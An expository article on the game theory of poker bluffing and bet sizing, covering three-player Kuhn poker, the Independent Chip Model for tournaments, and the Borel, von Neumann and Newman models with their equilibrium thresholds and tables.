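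In the last row, player 2 does badly because he has guessed wrong about which equilibrium player 3 is playing. He sometimes calls player 3's bets with a queen, which can only beat a jack. This is reasonable in the equilibrium he assumes, where player 3 bluffs with half of his jacks. But player 3 is playing another equilibrium, in which he bluffs only with queens, so all of those calls lose. Player 2 loses 50% more than he would in either equilibrium, even though each player's strategy is part of one. He can avoid this by bluffing equally often with jacks and queens, but Szafron and colleagues prove that this protects him only if the others stay within the same family of equilibria.

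A player who can move money between opponents also has a reason to form an alliance. In *Simplified three player Kuhn poker*, Billingham (2017) analysed a version of the game in which only the third player can make the first bet. When the bet is a fifth of the pot, several bluffing rates earn that player the same amount. A higher rate helps the second player at the first player's expense, so two friends at the table could use it to help each other.

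Billingham also found that, in a further simplified version of the game, some equilibria rely mostly on the first player to call bluffs and others rely mostly on the second. Each would rather the other did it. When the bet is less than a seventh of the pot, the equilibrium strategy with the best worst case for each of them is to rely on the other to call. If both do this, neither calls often enough, and the third player can profit by bluffing more. In a two-player game, Ben can't rely on anyone else to call.

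Finding an equilibrium is also harder with three players, even in a game this small. In *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2026) reports that an earlier method failed to solve the full three-player Kuhn game in 24 hours. After he added limits on the possible values of some variables, finding equilibria took less than 17 seconds. Finding them faster does not help a player choose between them or make opponents choose the same one.

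Still, a strategy without a guarantee can do well. Ganzfried and colleagues tested an equilibrium strategy for three-player Kuhn poker against ten programs that students had written for a class. They played every group of three programs in all six seating orders, dealing the same cards each time to reduce luck. The equilibrium strategy finished first, about 11 per cent ahead of the best student program. Several student programs lost heavily, so the result is better evidence of how the strategy performs against a mixed field than against strong opponents or an alliance.

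### Tournament prizes

In a cash game, players can exchange their chips for money at any time. In a tournament, they play until one person has all the chips, and the prizes depend on the order in which players are eliminated. The winner takes all the chips but usually only part of the prize money, so doubling a stack does not double its value.

Players usually estimate this value with the Independent Chip Model (ICM). *The Independent Chip Model and Risk Aversion* (Gilbert, 2009) explains that the model sets each player's chance of finishing first equal to her share of the chips. To find the chances of finishing second, it removes the winner's chips and repeats the calculation with those that remain. It does the same for each lower place.

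Suppose Ann, Ben and a third player, Cleo, are the last three in a tournament with prizes of 500, 300 and 200 dollars. Each has 100 chips left, and there are 100 in the pot. Cleo has folded. Ann can give up or bet her last 100 chips. Under the ICM, the players' expected prizes in dollars are these:

| | Ann | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gives up the pot | 308 | 383 | 308 |
| Ann bets, Ben folds | 383 | 308 | 308 |
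| Ann bluffs, Ben calls | 200 | 450 | 350 |
| Ann has a winner, Ben calls | 450 | 200 | 350 |

A successful bluff gains Ann 75 dollars and a failed one costs her 108, so she needs Ben to fold 59 per cent of the time, instead of 50 per cent in a cash game. A correct call gains Ben 142 dollars and a wrong one costs him 108, so he needs to catch a bluff 43 per cent of the time, instead of 33. The prizes make a failed bluff more costly, but they also discourage calling. If we solve for indifference as before, Ben calls less often than in a cash game, and bluffs make up a larger share of Ann's bets.

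They also remove Ann's guarantee. If 43 per cent of her bets are bluffs, Ben expects 308 dollars whether he calls or folds. In Basic Endgame, his choice would make no difference to Ann either, but here she expects 383 dollars when he folds and only 342 when he calls. Ben can cost her more than 40 dollars by calling, at no cost to himself, and all of that money goes to Cleo, who isn't in the hand.

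Gilbert proved that under the ICM, if two players make a bet that is fair in chips, both lower their expected prize and every player who stays out gains. The result holds as long as at least one remaining player will finish with less than the second prize.

The ICM is a fairly good approximation. Kim (2025), in *Empirical Validation of the Independent Chip Model*, compared its predictions with the results of 33,478 players in real tournaments. Its squared error was about a third smaller than that of a simple rule that players finish in the order of their current chip counts. In a smaller sample with at most ten players left, the ICM undervalued the largest stacks by about 0.6 per cent of the prize money and overvalued the smallest by about 0.4 per cent.

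The ICM also leaves out who has to act first and who can put pressure on whom. *ICM Out! Better Tournament Strategy from Computed Continuations, vs. Solvers and LLMs* (2026) points out that a player with the most chips can bet enough to eliminate a short-stacked opponent without risking elimination herself. The opponent must then fold or risk elimination by calling.

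## Which hands should be used to bluff?

In the stud hand, Ann could bluff with queens or any other losing card, because they all lose to Ben's kings. Usually, though, some weak hands would win a showdown now and then and others hardly ever would, so a player has to choose which ones to bluff with.

Borel's and von Neumann's random-number models show which hands to bluff with. Each hand is a number between 0 and 1, and the higher number wins. Every number is equally likely, so a hand of 0.7 beats 70 per cent of the hands the opponent might hold. A player can't infer anything about her opponent's number from her own. Warmbrand (2006) points out in *Best Response to Tight and Loose Opponents* that this is not quite true of real cards, since a player with four aces knows that nobody else has an ace. But Warmbrand considers the effect small in Texas hold'em, where each player has only two private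 cards.

In both games, Ann looks at her number and may bet a fixed fraction *s* of the pot. If she bets, Ben may call or fold. The games differ only in what happens when she doesn't bet. In Borel's game she has to fold, and in von Neumann's she checks and the players compare hands.

### Borel's game

Ben calls with every hand above some threshold *T* and folds the rest. If Ann bets a hand below *T*, Ben calls only with better hands, so her bet is a hopeless bluff. She is indifferent between betting and folding when he folds at the break-even rate:

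*T* = *s* ÷ (1 + *s*)

Against a pot-sized bet, Ben folds the lower half of his hands.

Ann bets every hand above *T*, but if she bet nothing else, Ben would do better to fold some of the hands he is supposed to call with. Suppose she also bets a fraction *p* of the hands below *T*. If Ben calls with a hand of exactly *T*, he wins 1 + *s* from each of these bluffs and loses *s* to each of her better hands. He is indifferent between calling and folding when (1 + *s*)*Tp* = *s*(1 − *T*), which gives *p* = 1/(1 + *s*). For a pot-sized bet, Ann therefore bets the upper half of her hands and half of the lower half. A third of her bets are bluffs, as in Basic Endgame.

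Ann averages 37.5 chips from a pot of 100 and Ben gets the other 62.5. He gets more because Ann gives up the pot with every hand she doesn't bet, including some that would have won.

These equations fix how often Ann bluffs, but not which hands she uses. She could bluff with the hands from 0 to 0.25, with those from 0.25 to 0.5, or at random half the time with any hand below 0.5. If Ben plays correctly, she earns the same from each.

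### Von Neumann's game

When Ann can check, a hand of 0.7 earns an average of 70 chips without a bet. This gives her a reason to check her middling hands, which win many showdowns but would usually lose if Ben called a bet. In equilibrium, she bluffs with hands below a threshold *L*, value bets with hands above a higher threshold *H*, and checks everything in between. Ben's calling threshold *T* lies between *L* and *H*. Ferguson and Ferguson find the three thresholds from three indifference equations, written here with amounts as fractions of the pot.

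If Ben has a hand of exactly *T*, he beats all of Ann's bluffs and loses to all of her value bets. Calling earns him the same as folding when

(1 + *s*)*L* = *s*(1 − *H*)

If Ann has a hand of exactly *L*, checking wins the pot with probability *L*. Betting wins it with probability *T*, and otherwise loses her bet. The two are equal when

*T* − *s*(1 − *T*) = *L*

If she has a hand of exactly *H*, checking earns *H*. If she bets, Ben folds with probability *T*, calls with a worse hand with probability *H* − *T*, and calls with a better one with probability 1 − *H*. She is indifferent when

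*T* + (1 + *s*)(*H* − *T*) − *s*(1 − *H*) = *H*

This simplifies to *H* = (1 + *T*)/2, so *H* is halfway between Ben's calling threshold and 1. The bet size cancels out, so, as Warmbrand notes, the bettor can use this halfway rule for value bets of any size. A hand above the halfway point beats more than half of the hands that call, so a called bet makes money on average.

Solving the three equations gives

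*L* = *s* ÷ [(1 + 2*s*)(2 + *s*)]

*T* = *s*(3 + 2*s*) ÷ [(1 + 2*s*)(2 + *s*)]

*H* = (1 + 4*s* + 2*s*²) ÷ [(1 + 2*s*)(2 + *s*)]

For a pot-sized bet, Ann bluffs with hands below 1/9 and value bets with hands above 7/9, and Ben calls with hands above 5/9. For a half-pot bet, Ann bluffs below 0.1 and value bets above 0.7, and Ben calls above 0.4. The table below gives Ann's average results for a pot-sized bet into 100 chips when Ben plays his equilibrium strategy.

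| Ann's hand | If she checks | If she bets | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11.1 | Bluff |
| 0.1 | 10 | 11.1 | Bluff |
| 0.3 | 30 | 11.1 | Check |
| 0.5 | 50 | 11.1 | Check |
| 0.7 | 70 | 54.4 | Check |
| 0.9 | 90 | 114.4 | Value bet |
| 1 | 100 | 144.4 | Value bet |

A third of Ann's bets are again bluffs, but Ben calls only 44 per cent of the time instead of half. He can let her bluffs make a small profit because Ann would have won 11.1 chips by checking a hand of 1/9. He still calls with exactly half of the hands that beat 1/9.

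Ann averages 55.6 chips a hand. If she always checked, she would average 50, so the right to bet is worth 5.6 chips, or 1/18 of the pot. Her bluffs contribute only 0.6 of this directly, and her value bets contribute 4.9. But the profit from her value bets depends on her bluffs, as it did in Basic Endgame. If she kept betting every hand above 7/9 but stopped bluffing, Ben's best response would be to call only with hands above 0.85. Ann would then average 49.2 chips, slightly less than the 50 she gets by always checking.

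Neither player needs to randomize in this equilibrium. Ann always bluffs with a hand of 0.05 and never with a hand of 0.2, and Ben still can't tell whether she is bluffing when she bets. Norman, in *Bluffing as a mixed strategy*, shows that this depends on having a single bet size. If the bettor can choose among many sizes, von Neumann's equilibrium no longer exists, and Norman gives one in which the bettor bluffs at random with low hands.

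### Why the worst hands in one game and better ones in the other?

In the table, Ann's bet earns 11.1 chips with any hand below 5/9, because Ben calls only with hands above 5/9 and so beats all of these hands when he calls. But the better her hand, the more she gives up by not checking. Compared with checking, bluffing with a hand of 0 gains her 11.1 chips, bluffing with 0.1 gains about 1, and bluffing with 0.3 loses about 19. She should therefore bluff with her worst hands. The king in Billingham's three-card example is a poor bluff for the same reason.

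In Borel's game, every hand that Ann doesn't bet earns nothing, so she gives up nothing by bluffing with 0.45 instead of 0.05. The 0.45 hand does slightly better if Ben calls too often, because it sometimes wins the showdown. Ferguson and Ferguson therefore recommend bluffing with the best of the hands below *T*. For a pot-sized bet, these are the hands from 0.25 to 0.5, so Ann bets everything above 0.25.

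Ann's bets with hands between 0.25 and 0.5 are bluffs by the usual definition. These hands lose whenever Ben plays correctly and calls, so she profits from them only when he folds, and some of the hands he folds are better than hers. Warmbrand describes Borel's game as having no bluffing because Ann's strategy looks so much like ordinary betting.

The preference for better hands in Borel's game is also much weaker than the preference for bad ones in von Neumann's. If Ben makes no errors, Ann loses nothing by bluffing with the wrong hands in Borel's game, but in von Neumann's she loses money even then.

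A real player who can check is roughly in the position of von Neumann's bettor. A player who faces a bet with a hand too weak to call is closer to Borel's bettor, because she gets nothing if she folds. Ferguson, Ferguson and Gawargy find in *Uniform(0,1) Two-Person Poker Models* that she should bluff-raise with the best of the hands she would otherwise fold.

So far we have assumed that no more cards will be dealt, but in most rounds of real poker there are more to come. To imitate this, *Von Neumann and Newman poker with a flip of hand values* (Bernasconi, Lorenz and Spöhel) changes von Neumann's game so that the lower hand sometimes wins the showdown. Ann still bluffs with her worst hands, but she needs fewer bluffs because the chance of winning with the lower hand gives Ben another reason to call. If the lower hand wins 20 per cent of showdowns, bluffs make up 22 per cent of her pot-sized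 bets instead of 33 per cent.

Ann stops bluffing once the lower hand wins more than a third of showdowns. Calling a pot-sized bet breaks even if the call wins a third of the time, so Ben should call with every hand, and Ann bets the better half of hers. The extra luck increases her advantage at first. Her average rises from 55.6 chips to 58.3 as the lower hand's chance of winning goes from zero to a third, then falls to 50 when every showdown is a coin toss.

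### Mistakes and admissible strategies

If several equilibrium strategies guarantee the same amount, a player can choose the one that earns most when her opponent makes a mistake. Ferguson and Ferguson call a strategy a *mistake* if some equilibrium strategy for the opponent earns more against it than the value of the game. A strategy is *admissible* if no other strategy does better against one of the opponent's strategies without doing worse against another.

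Suppose that in Borel's game, with a pot-sized bet, Ben calls with every hand above 0.4 instead of 0.5. Whether this costs him anything depends on which hands Ann bluffs with. If she bluffs with the hands from 0 to 0.25, she still averages 37.5 chips. Ben's extra calls beat all of her bluffs and lose to all of her value bets, so he breaks even on them. If she bluffs with the hands from 0.25 to 0.5, she averages 39 chips, because some of her bluffs beat some of his extra calls.

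If Ben makes the opposite error and calls only with hands above 0.6, Ann averages 39 chips with either set of bluffs. Bluffing with the better hands therefore does at least as well in both cases, and according to Ferguson and Ferguson, it is Ann's only admissible equilibrium strategy.

In von Neumann's game, Ann has only one equilibrium strategy, but Ben has more than one. With a pot-sized bet, any hand of his between 1/9 and 7/9 beats all of her bluffs and loses to all of her value bets, so he earns the same by calling with any of them. He could call with every hand above 5/9, or he could call with every hand above 7/9 and one time in three with each hand between 1/9 and 7/9. Both strategies hold Ann to 55.6 chips.

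Suppose Ann mistakenly bluffs with the hands from 2/9 to 3/9 and checks those from 0 to 1/9. If Ben calls with everything above 5/9, her mistake costs her an average of 2.5 chips a hand. If he calls one time in three, it costs her 0.6 chips, because her new bluffs sometimes beat the hands he calls with. Choosing the plain threshold never hurts Ben, and it helps him more when Ann bluffs with the wrong hands.

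Spears (2026), in *Limit Continuous Poker*, proves that the caller's only admissible equilibrium strategy is to call with hands above a certain threshold and fold the rest. If he sometimes calls with a weak hand and folds a stronger one, he can swap the two and call just as often. The swap never lowers his payoff, and raises it when the bettor's hand lies between the two.

In Ben's other equilibrium strategies, he calls with a third of the hands between 1/9 and 7/9 on average, but not mainly with the weakest ones. For every hand Ann might hold in this range, he must call with no more than a third of the hands between 1/9 and hers. Ferguson and Ferguson give only the condition on the average, which isn't enough. If Ben called with the hands from 1/9 to 3/9 and folded those from 3/9 to 7/9, Ann could average 78 chips by betting a hand of 0.4, compared with 40 by checking it.

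Admissibility can leave more than one strategy. Ferguson and colleagues also study a version of the game in which Ben may bet if Ann checks. With pot-sized bets, Ann can bet the best sixth of her hands and check the next best sixth, or she can do the reverse. Either way, if Ben bets, she calls with the hands she checked.

Both strategies are admissible, but they profit from different errors. Betting the best hands earns more if Ben is too timid to bet his own good hands after she checks. Betting the next best earns more if he folds good hands when she bets. Ferguson and colleagues prefer to bet the best hands because Ben is more likely to check a good hand by mistake than to fold one. He should start betting for value at 2/3, so he has to be only slightly timid to check a hand just above that. But he should call a bet with anything above 1/2, so he would have to be very timid to fold the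 same hand.

### With a finite pack

A real pack doesn't contain infinitely many cards. Krityakierne, Thanatipanonda and Zeilberger, in *von Neumann and Newman Pokers with Finite Decks*, solved von Neumann's game by computer for packs numbered from 1 upwards, with one card for each player. For packs of up to nine cards, they compared every possible set of cards Ann might bet with every possible set Ben might call with. They did not assume that she should bluff with the lowest cards, but the search gave that result anyway. These are some of their solutions for a pot-sized bet, with Ben playing a simple threshold:

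| Cards in the pack | Ann bluffs with | Ann value bets | Ben calls with | Ann's gain, pot of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 6, 7 | 5 to 7 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 1 | 7, 8 | 6 to 8 | 5.4 |
| 9 | 1 | 8, 9 | 6 to 9 | 5.6 |
| 18 | 1, 2 | 15 to 18 | 11 to 18 | 5.6 |

The thresholds match von Neumann's exactly when the number of cards is a multiple of nine. For other packs, Ann gains slightly less.

In small packs, the players may have to randomise. In a four-card pack, Ann has only one card worth betting for value. She needs one bluff for every two value bets, so she bluffs with the 1 half the time. In a three-card pack, she gains nothing by betting if the bet is the size of the pot. If the bet is half the pot, she bluffs with the lowest card one time in three, as Kuhn's second player does after a check.

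With the seven-card pack, Ben must call with the 6 and the 7, and he can choose the 3, the 4 or the 5 as his third calling card. He can't choose the 2, because Ann could then bet the 3 and average 50 chips instead of the 33 she gets by checking.

Krityakierne and colleagues also propose a solution for one bettor and two possible callers with random numbers as hands, though they have not proved it. The callers use the same strategy, and neither knows what the other will do. When the bet is two thirds of the pot, Ann bluffs with hands below 0.14 and value bets above 0.83, and each opponent calls above 0.64. She still bluffs with her worst hands, but bluffs make up 45 per cent of her bets, compared with 29 per cent against a single opponent. A player who calls a bluff can now lose to the other caller, so he calls only if Ann is more likely to be bluffing than she would need to be against him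 alone.

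## How large should the bet be?

So far the size of Ann's bet has been given, but on the last round of a no-limit game she can choose it. With 100 chips in the pot and 300 in the shorter stack, she could bet 20, 100 or all 300. In models of a single round of betting, she should bet the pot, bet the maximum, or bet more with better hands, depending on when she chooses the size and whether Ben can hold a hand that beats her value bets.

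### One size for every hand

Suppose Ann and Ben play von Neumann's game, and Ann must choose one bet size before the deal and use it for every bet. If both then play the equilibrium thresholds for that size, her average gain over always checking, as a fraction of the pot, is

gain = *s* ÷ [2(1 + 2*s*)(2 + *s*)]

| Bet into a pot of 100 | Hands Ann bluffs with | Hands Ann value bets | Hands Ben calls with | Ann's gain in chips |
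|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7.4% | 37.0% | 74.1% | 3.7 |
| 50 | 10.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% | 5.0 |
| 100 | 11.1% | 22.2% | 44.4% | 5.6 |
| 200 | 10.0% | 15.0% | 30.0% | 5.0 |
| 400 | 7.4% | 9.3% | 18.5% | 3.7 |

She does best by betting the pot. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by *s* shows why:

gain = 1 ÷ [10 + 4(*s* + 1/*s*)]

The sum *s* + 1/*s* is smallest when *s* = 1. It is the same for *s* and 1/*s*, so a bet of half the pot gains exactly as much as a bet of twice the pot. The larger bet is four times the size, but Ann makes half as many value bets with it and Ben calls half as often. He calls a 200-chip bet only with good hands, and these beat many of the hands she could profitably bet 50 chips with.

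Ann doesn't have to be precise. A bet of 70 or 140 chips gains 5.4, almost as much as a bet of 100.

Ferguson and Ferguson point out that this result assumes a bet size fixed before play begins. It also depends on the other rules of von Neumann's game, in which Ben can only call or fold. Ferguson and colleagues found that if he may also raise, Ann's best bet is 1.10 times the pot, and Ben's best raise is always the size of the pot after he has matched her bet. Her gain falls from 5.6 chips to 4.8.

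They also solved a game in which Ben may bet if Ann checks, but neither may raise, and both must bet the same fixed size. This game favours Ben, most of all when the bet is about 1.62 times the pot. For a game with two possible callers instead of one, Krityakierne and colleagues put the best fixed bet at about 2.07 antes, which is only 0.69 times the three-ante pot.

### When Ben can beat only a bluff

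In Basic Endgame, Ann has either a sure winner or a sure loser. At equilibrium her bluffs earn nothing, whatever their size, so she should choose the size that earns most with her winners. With a winner, she always takes the pot, and she also wins the bet when Ben calls. He calls a bet of *s* times the pot with probability 1/(1 + *s*), so her extra profit is on average *s*/(1 + *s*) of the pot.

With 100 chips in the pot, a bet of 50 therefore earns Ann an extra 33 chips on average when she has a winning hand, a bet of 100 earns 50, a bet of 200 earns 67 and a bet of 300 earns 75. Ben calls larger bets less often, but the extra chips Ann wins when he does call more than make up for this, so she should bet as much as the rules and the stacks allow.

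William Cutler reached this conclusion in an unpublished 1976 paper, which Ferguson and Ferguson summarise. In Cutler's version of the game, the bettor sees her card and then chooses any bet size up to a maximum. If she has a winner a quarter of the time, she averages 37.5 chips a hand when the maximum is the pot and 41.7 when it is twice the pot. However high the maximum, she can't average more than 50, which is twice what her cards would win without betting.

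Ben should always fold once Ann's chance of having a winner reaches *w* = (1 + *s*)/(1 + 2*s*), a threshold that falls towards one half as the bet grows. If Ann has a winner 60 per cent of the time, a bet of 200 chips wins her the whole pot, and a larger bet gains her nothing more. Ferguson and Ferguson's summary of Cutler gives the threshold as *s*/(1 + *s*), but this conflicts with their own solution earlier in the paper.

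Large bets work better here than in von Neumann's game because Ben has no hand that beats the hands Ann bets for value. In von Neumann's game, a larger bet makes Ben fold hands that Ann beats, but he still calls with the hands that beat her.

### Facing a bet below the maximum

Suppose the maximum bet is 200 chips and Ann bets only 100. Ben might suspect that the smaller size means something, but Cutler found that Ben only needs to keep his calling rate within certain limits, whatever the size means.

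If Ben calls a bet of 100 less than half the time, Ann can profit by bluffing with that amount. When she bets 200 with a winner, he calls a third of the time, so she earns an extra 66.7 chips on average. She would earn more by betting 100 with her winners if he called that bet more than two thirds of the time. He should therefore call a bet of 100 between 50 and 66.7 per cent of the time.

In general, if the maximum is *S* and Ann bets *s*, Ben should call at least as often as the equilibrium calling rate for a bet of *s*, and with a probability of at most

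*S* ÷ [(1 + *S*)*s*], or 1 if this is smaller.

| Ann's bet, with a maximum of 200 | Lowest safe calling rate | Highest safe calling rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66.7% | 100% |
| 100 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 150 | 40% | 44.4% |
| 200 | 33.3% | 33.3% |

If Ben calls at a rate between the two limits, Ann loses by betting less than the maximum with any hand. If he calls 60 per cent of her 100-chip bets, for example, she loses an average of 20 chips on each bluff, and each winning hand earns her an extra 60 chips instead of the 66.7 it would earn with a bet of 200. At the lower limit, he would still gain from her smaller value bets, but she would lose nothing on her smaller bluffs. Ben can call every bet of 50, because a winning hand then earns her only 50 extra chips.

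Ferguson and Ferguson also warn the bettor against letting the size of her bet depend on whether she has a winner. If Ann bets 200 with her winners and 50 with her bluffs, Ben can fold to every bet of 200 and call every bet of 50. She can still use different sizes for different hands, as long as Ben can't tell her bluffs from her value bets by their size.

### Two sizes

Richard Bellman and David Blackwell showed how to do this in 1949. They gave the bettor in Borel's game a choice of two sizes, and Ferguson and Ferguson set out the solution. Suppose Ann may bet 50 or 100 chips into a pot of 100, and must fold if she doesn't bet. At equilibrium she plays as follows:

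| | Bets 100 | Bets 50 | Folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands above 5/6 | all | none | none |
| Hands from 1/3 to 5/6 | none | all | none |
| Hands below 1/3 | a quarter | half | a quarter |

Ben calls a bet of 100 with any hand above 1/2 and a bet of 50 with any hand above 1/3.

Ann bets 100 for value with one in six of her possible hands and as a bluff with one in twelve, so a third of her larger bets are bluffs. She bets 50 for value with half of her possible hands and as a bluff with one in six, so a quarter of her smaller bets are bluffs. These are the same bluff shares as in Basic Endgame. Ben can infer from a bet of 50 that Ann doesn't have one of her best hands, but he can't tell whether she is bluffing.

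### Any size, chosen after seeing the hand

Donald Newman went further in 1959 and let the bettor in von Neumann's game choose any size at all after seeing her hand. In the solution, published as *A Model for “Real” Poker*, Ann checks hands between 1/7 and 4/7. She value bets with everything above 4/7, betting more with better hands, and bluffs with everything below 1/7. Converted from antes to fractions of the pot, the solution is this:

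- Ann makes a value bet of size *s* with the hand 1 − 3/[7(1 + *s*)²].
- She makes a bluff of size *s* with the hand (1 + 3*s*)/[7(1 + *s*)³].
- Ben calls a bet of size *s* with any hand above 1 − 6/[7(1 + *s*)].

| Bet into a pot of 100 | Ann's strong hand | Ann's weak hand | Ben calls above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.726 | 0.128 | 0.314 |
| 50 | 0.810 | 0.106 | 0.429 |
| 100 | 0.893 | 0.071 | 0.571 |
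| 200 | 0.952 | 0.037 | 0.714 |
| 300 | 0.973 | 0.022 | 0.786 |

Ann now gains 1/14 of the pot, or 7.1 chips, compared with 5.6 when all her bets have to be the size of the pot. She also bets with 57 per cent of her hands instead of 33 per cent. Nearly half of her bets are smaller than half the pot, and about three in ten are larger than the pot.

Ben's calling thresholds must make Ann's bluffs earn the same at every size. If one size earned more than the others, she would make all her bluffs at that size, and he would then know that every other bet was for value. A hand of exactly 1/7 wins 14.3 chips on average if she checks it, so a bluff must earn 14.3 chips too. This gives *T* − *s*(1 − *T*) = 1/7, where *T* is Ben's threshold for a bet of size *s*.

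Ann then chooses the best size for each strong hand. Suppose she has a hand of 0.9, so that Ben beats her 10 per cent of the time. If she bets 100, he calls with 42.9 per cent of his hands. She wins an extra 100 chips against 32.9 per cent of his hands and loses 100 to the other 10 per cent, so the bet earns 22.9 chips more than a check. Here is the same calculation for other sizes:

| Bet with a hand of 0.9 | Ben calls | Gain over checking |
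|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57.1% | 18.6 |
| 100 | 42.9% | 22.9 |
| 200 | 28.6% | 17.1 |
| 300 | 21.4% | 4.3 |
| 400 | 17.1% | −11.4 |

The best bet with this hand is 107 chips. It is 46 chips with a hand of 0.8, 193 with 0.95 and 555 with 0.99. As Ann's hand approaches a certain winner, the best bet grows without limit, which agrees with Cutler's result for Basic Endgame.

Newman was puzzled that the number 7 appears throughout the solution, and wrote: "I leave to the numerologists the explanation of this mystical appearance." In fact it comes from counting the bluffs. Let *L* be the highest hand that Ann bluffs with. The reasoning above then gives a value bet of size *s* to the hand 1 − (1 − *L*)/[2(1 + *s*)²]. To keep Ben indifferent, she needs *s*/(1 + *s*) bluffs of that size for every value bet. Adding up the bluffs for all sizes gives

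*L* = (1 − *L*) ∫ *s*/(1 + *s*)⁴ d*s* = (1 − *L*)/6

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. The solution is *L* = 1/7.

### Why the size doesn't give the hand away

If Ben knows Newman's solution and Ann bets 100 chips, he can work out that her hand is either 0.893 or 0.071. This doesn't help him if his own hand lies between the two, because calling still wins if she is bluffing and loses if she isn't, just as in Basic Endgame.

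Ann's opponent cares about how likely each hand is. Ann bets between 95 and 105 chips for value with hands between 0.887 and 0.898, about 1.07 per cent of her hands, and as a bluff with hands between 0.069 and 0.074, about 0.54 per cent. About a third of these bets are therefore bluffs, which is the correct share for a pot-sized bet.

She gets this ratio by increasing her bet faster as her weak hands get worse than as her strong hands get better. Around 100 chips, the bet rises twice as fast among the weak hands, so any narrow range of sizes contains half as many bluffs as value bets. Around 300 chips, it rises only a third faster, so there are three bluffs for every four value bets.

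In general, the number of bluffs per value bet is *s*/(1 + *s*), which increases with the size of the bet. Spears derives this ratio but later writes that larger bluffs need fewer bluffing hands. The total number of bluffing hands can be smaller, because Ann has few hands strong enough to bet large amounts for value, but she needs more bluffs for each of those value bets.

In *Sequential Rationality in Continuous No-Limit Poker*, Norman (2014) objects to Newman's solution because, after a bet of one exact size, Ben should think the two hands that make that bet equally likely. Half of Ann's bets of that size would then be bluffs, and Ben would gain by calling with any hand between the two. Norman repairs the solution by having each weak hand choose among several sizes at random, which leaves Ann's gain at 1/14 of the pot. But a bet of one exact size has probability zero, so the odds that it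 came from either hand depend on how one defines them. Bernasconi and colleagues, like Spears, use the proportion of weak and strong hands among bets in a narrow range of sizes, and by that definition Newman's solution needs no repair.

Ann also has some freedom in choosing which weak hands make which bluffs, because against Ben's equilibrium strategy any hand below 1/7 earns 14.3 chips with a bluff of any size. Bernasconi and colleagues note that Newman gave the largest bluffs to the best of these hands, the reverse of the order in the table. Spears prefers to give the largest bluffs to the worst hands, because a caller who calls too often probably does so mainly against small bets, and a hand of 0.13 is more likely than a hand of 0.01 to win the showdown if called. This argument depends on which mistakes callers actually make, and Spears doesn't claim to have proved it. Ferguson and Ferguson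 give the same advice for Bellman and Blackwell's two bet sizes.

### Raises and luck

Newman's solution relies on Ben being unable to raise. When Ann bets 100, her best possible hand is 0.893. If Ben has 0.95, he knows he is ahead and could raise without risk. He could also raise as a bluff, since he knows she doesn't have one of the very best hands. Ferguson and colleagues therefore warn that the strategy would be poor in a game with raises. Ann would need to make some of her smaller bets with her very best hands, so that Ben could not raise them safely.

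Bernasconi and colleagues instead added luck to Newman's game, as they did with von Neumann's, by letting the lower hand win some of the showdowns. If the lower hand wins 20 per cent of showdowns, Ann never bets less than a third of the pot. Ben would call any smaller bet with every hand, since even his worst hands would win often enough to pay for the call. She bets exactly a third of the pot with hands between 0.5 and 0.64, and more with better ones.

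Ann's average result rises from 57.1 chips to 59.8 and keeps rising as the luck increases, approaching 64.6 chips when every showdown is almost a coin toss. With a fixed pot-sized bet, too much luck reduces her advantage. The results differ because her bet size is unlimited here, and even a tiny edge is worth a lot to a player who can bet enough on it. Bernasconi and colleagues expect that with a limit on bets, Ann's result would again rise at first and then fall.

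### A minimum and a maximum

In real games, players' stacks limit how much they can bet, and the rules usually set a minimum. According to Ferguson and colleagues, Cutler's 1976 paper solved Newman's game for bets between a minimum and a maximum. Sakai published the solution for a maximum alone in *A model for real poker with an upper bound of assets* (1986). Spears gives explicit formulas for both limits and shows how changing them affects each player.

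Let *m* be the minimum bet and *S* the maximum, both as fractions of the pot, and let

*q* = [*m*/(1 + *m*)]³ + [1/(1 + *S*)]³

Ann's gain, again as a fraction of the pot, is then

gain = (1 − *q*) ÷ (14 − 2*q*)

With no minimum and no maximum, *q* is zero and the gain is Newman's 1/14. If the minimum and the maximum are equal, Ann can bet only one size, and the formula reduces to the one for von Neumann's game.

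The strategies are similar to Newman's, except that many hands now share the largest and smallest sizes. If there is no minimum bet and the maximum is the pot, Ann bets the pot for value with every hand above 0.891 and as a bluff with every hand below 0.055. She makes smaller value bets with hands from 0.564 to 0.891 and smaller bluffs with hands from 0.055 to 0.127, and checks the rest.

The table compares her gain when she may choose any bet size up to the maximum with her gain when she must always bet the maximum. The pot is 100 chips and there is no minimum bet.

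| Maximum bet | Any size up to the maximum | Always the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.25 | 5.00 |
| 100 | 6.36 | 5.56 |
| 200 | 6.91 | 5.00 |
| No limit | 7.14 | – |

When Ann can choose her bet size, raising the maximum bet always increases her average gain. But a maximum equal to the pot gives her 89 per cent of what she could gain with no limit.

The formula also has a symmetry that Spears did not expect from the rules of the game. Replacing the limits *m* and *S* with 1/*S* and 1/*m* only swaps the two terms of *q*, so Ann's gain stays the same. For example, she gains 6.9 chips whether she may bet between half the pot and five times the pot, or between a fifth of the pot and twice the pot. A player who may bet any amount up to the pot gains as much as one who may bet any amount from the pot upwards. The equal gains from half-pot and double-pot bets in von Neumann's game are another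 example.

### Who gains from a higher maximum?

A higher maximum increases Ann's average, but it doesn't help all of her hands. The next table uses Spears's formulas to show how many more chips she earns by betting a hand than by checking it when there is no minimum bet.

| Ann's hand | Maximum 50 | Maximum 100 | Maximum 200 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5 | 12.7 | 13.8 | 14.3 |
| 0.75 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
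| 0.9 | 19.8 | 23.6 | 23.1 | 22.9 |
| 0.99 | 28.8 | 41.6 | 53.4 | 61.5 |

Ann gains with her best hands because she can bet more with them. But larger value bets also require more bluffs, so she bluffs with the lowest 14.3 per cent of hands when there is no limit, compared with the lowest 10.5 per cent when the maximum bet is 50 chips.

Because of these extra bluffs, Ben folds more often to bets of every size. The best hand Ann bluffs with is now stronger and would win more often if she checked it, so she will bluff with it only if Ben folds more often than before. If he did this only against large bets, Ann would make all her bluffs with large bets. Her small bets would then all be for value, and he would lose money by calling them with middling hands. He folds to a half-pot bet 40.3 per cent of the time if that is the maximum, and 42.9 per cent of the time if there is no limit.

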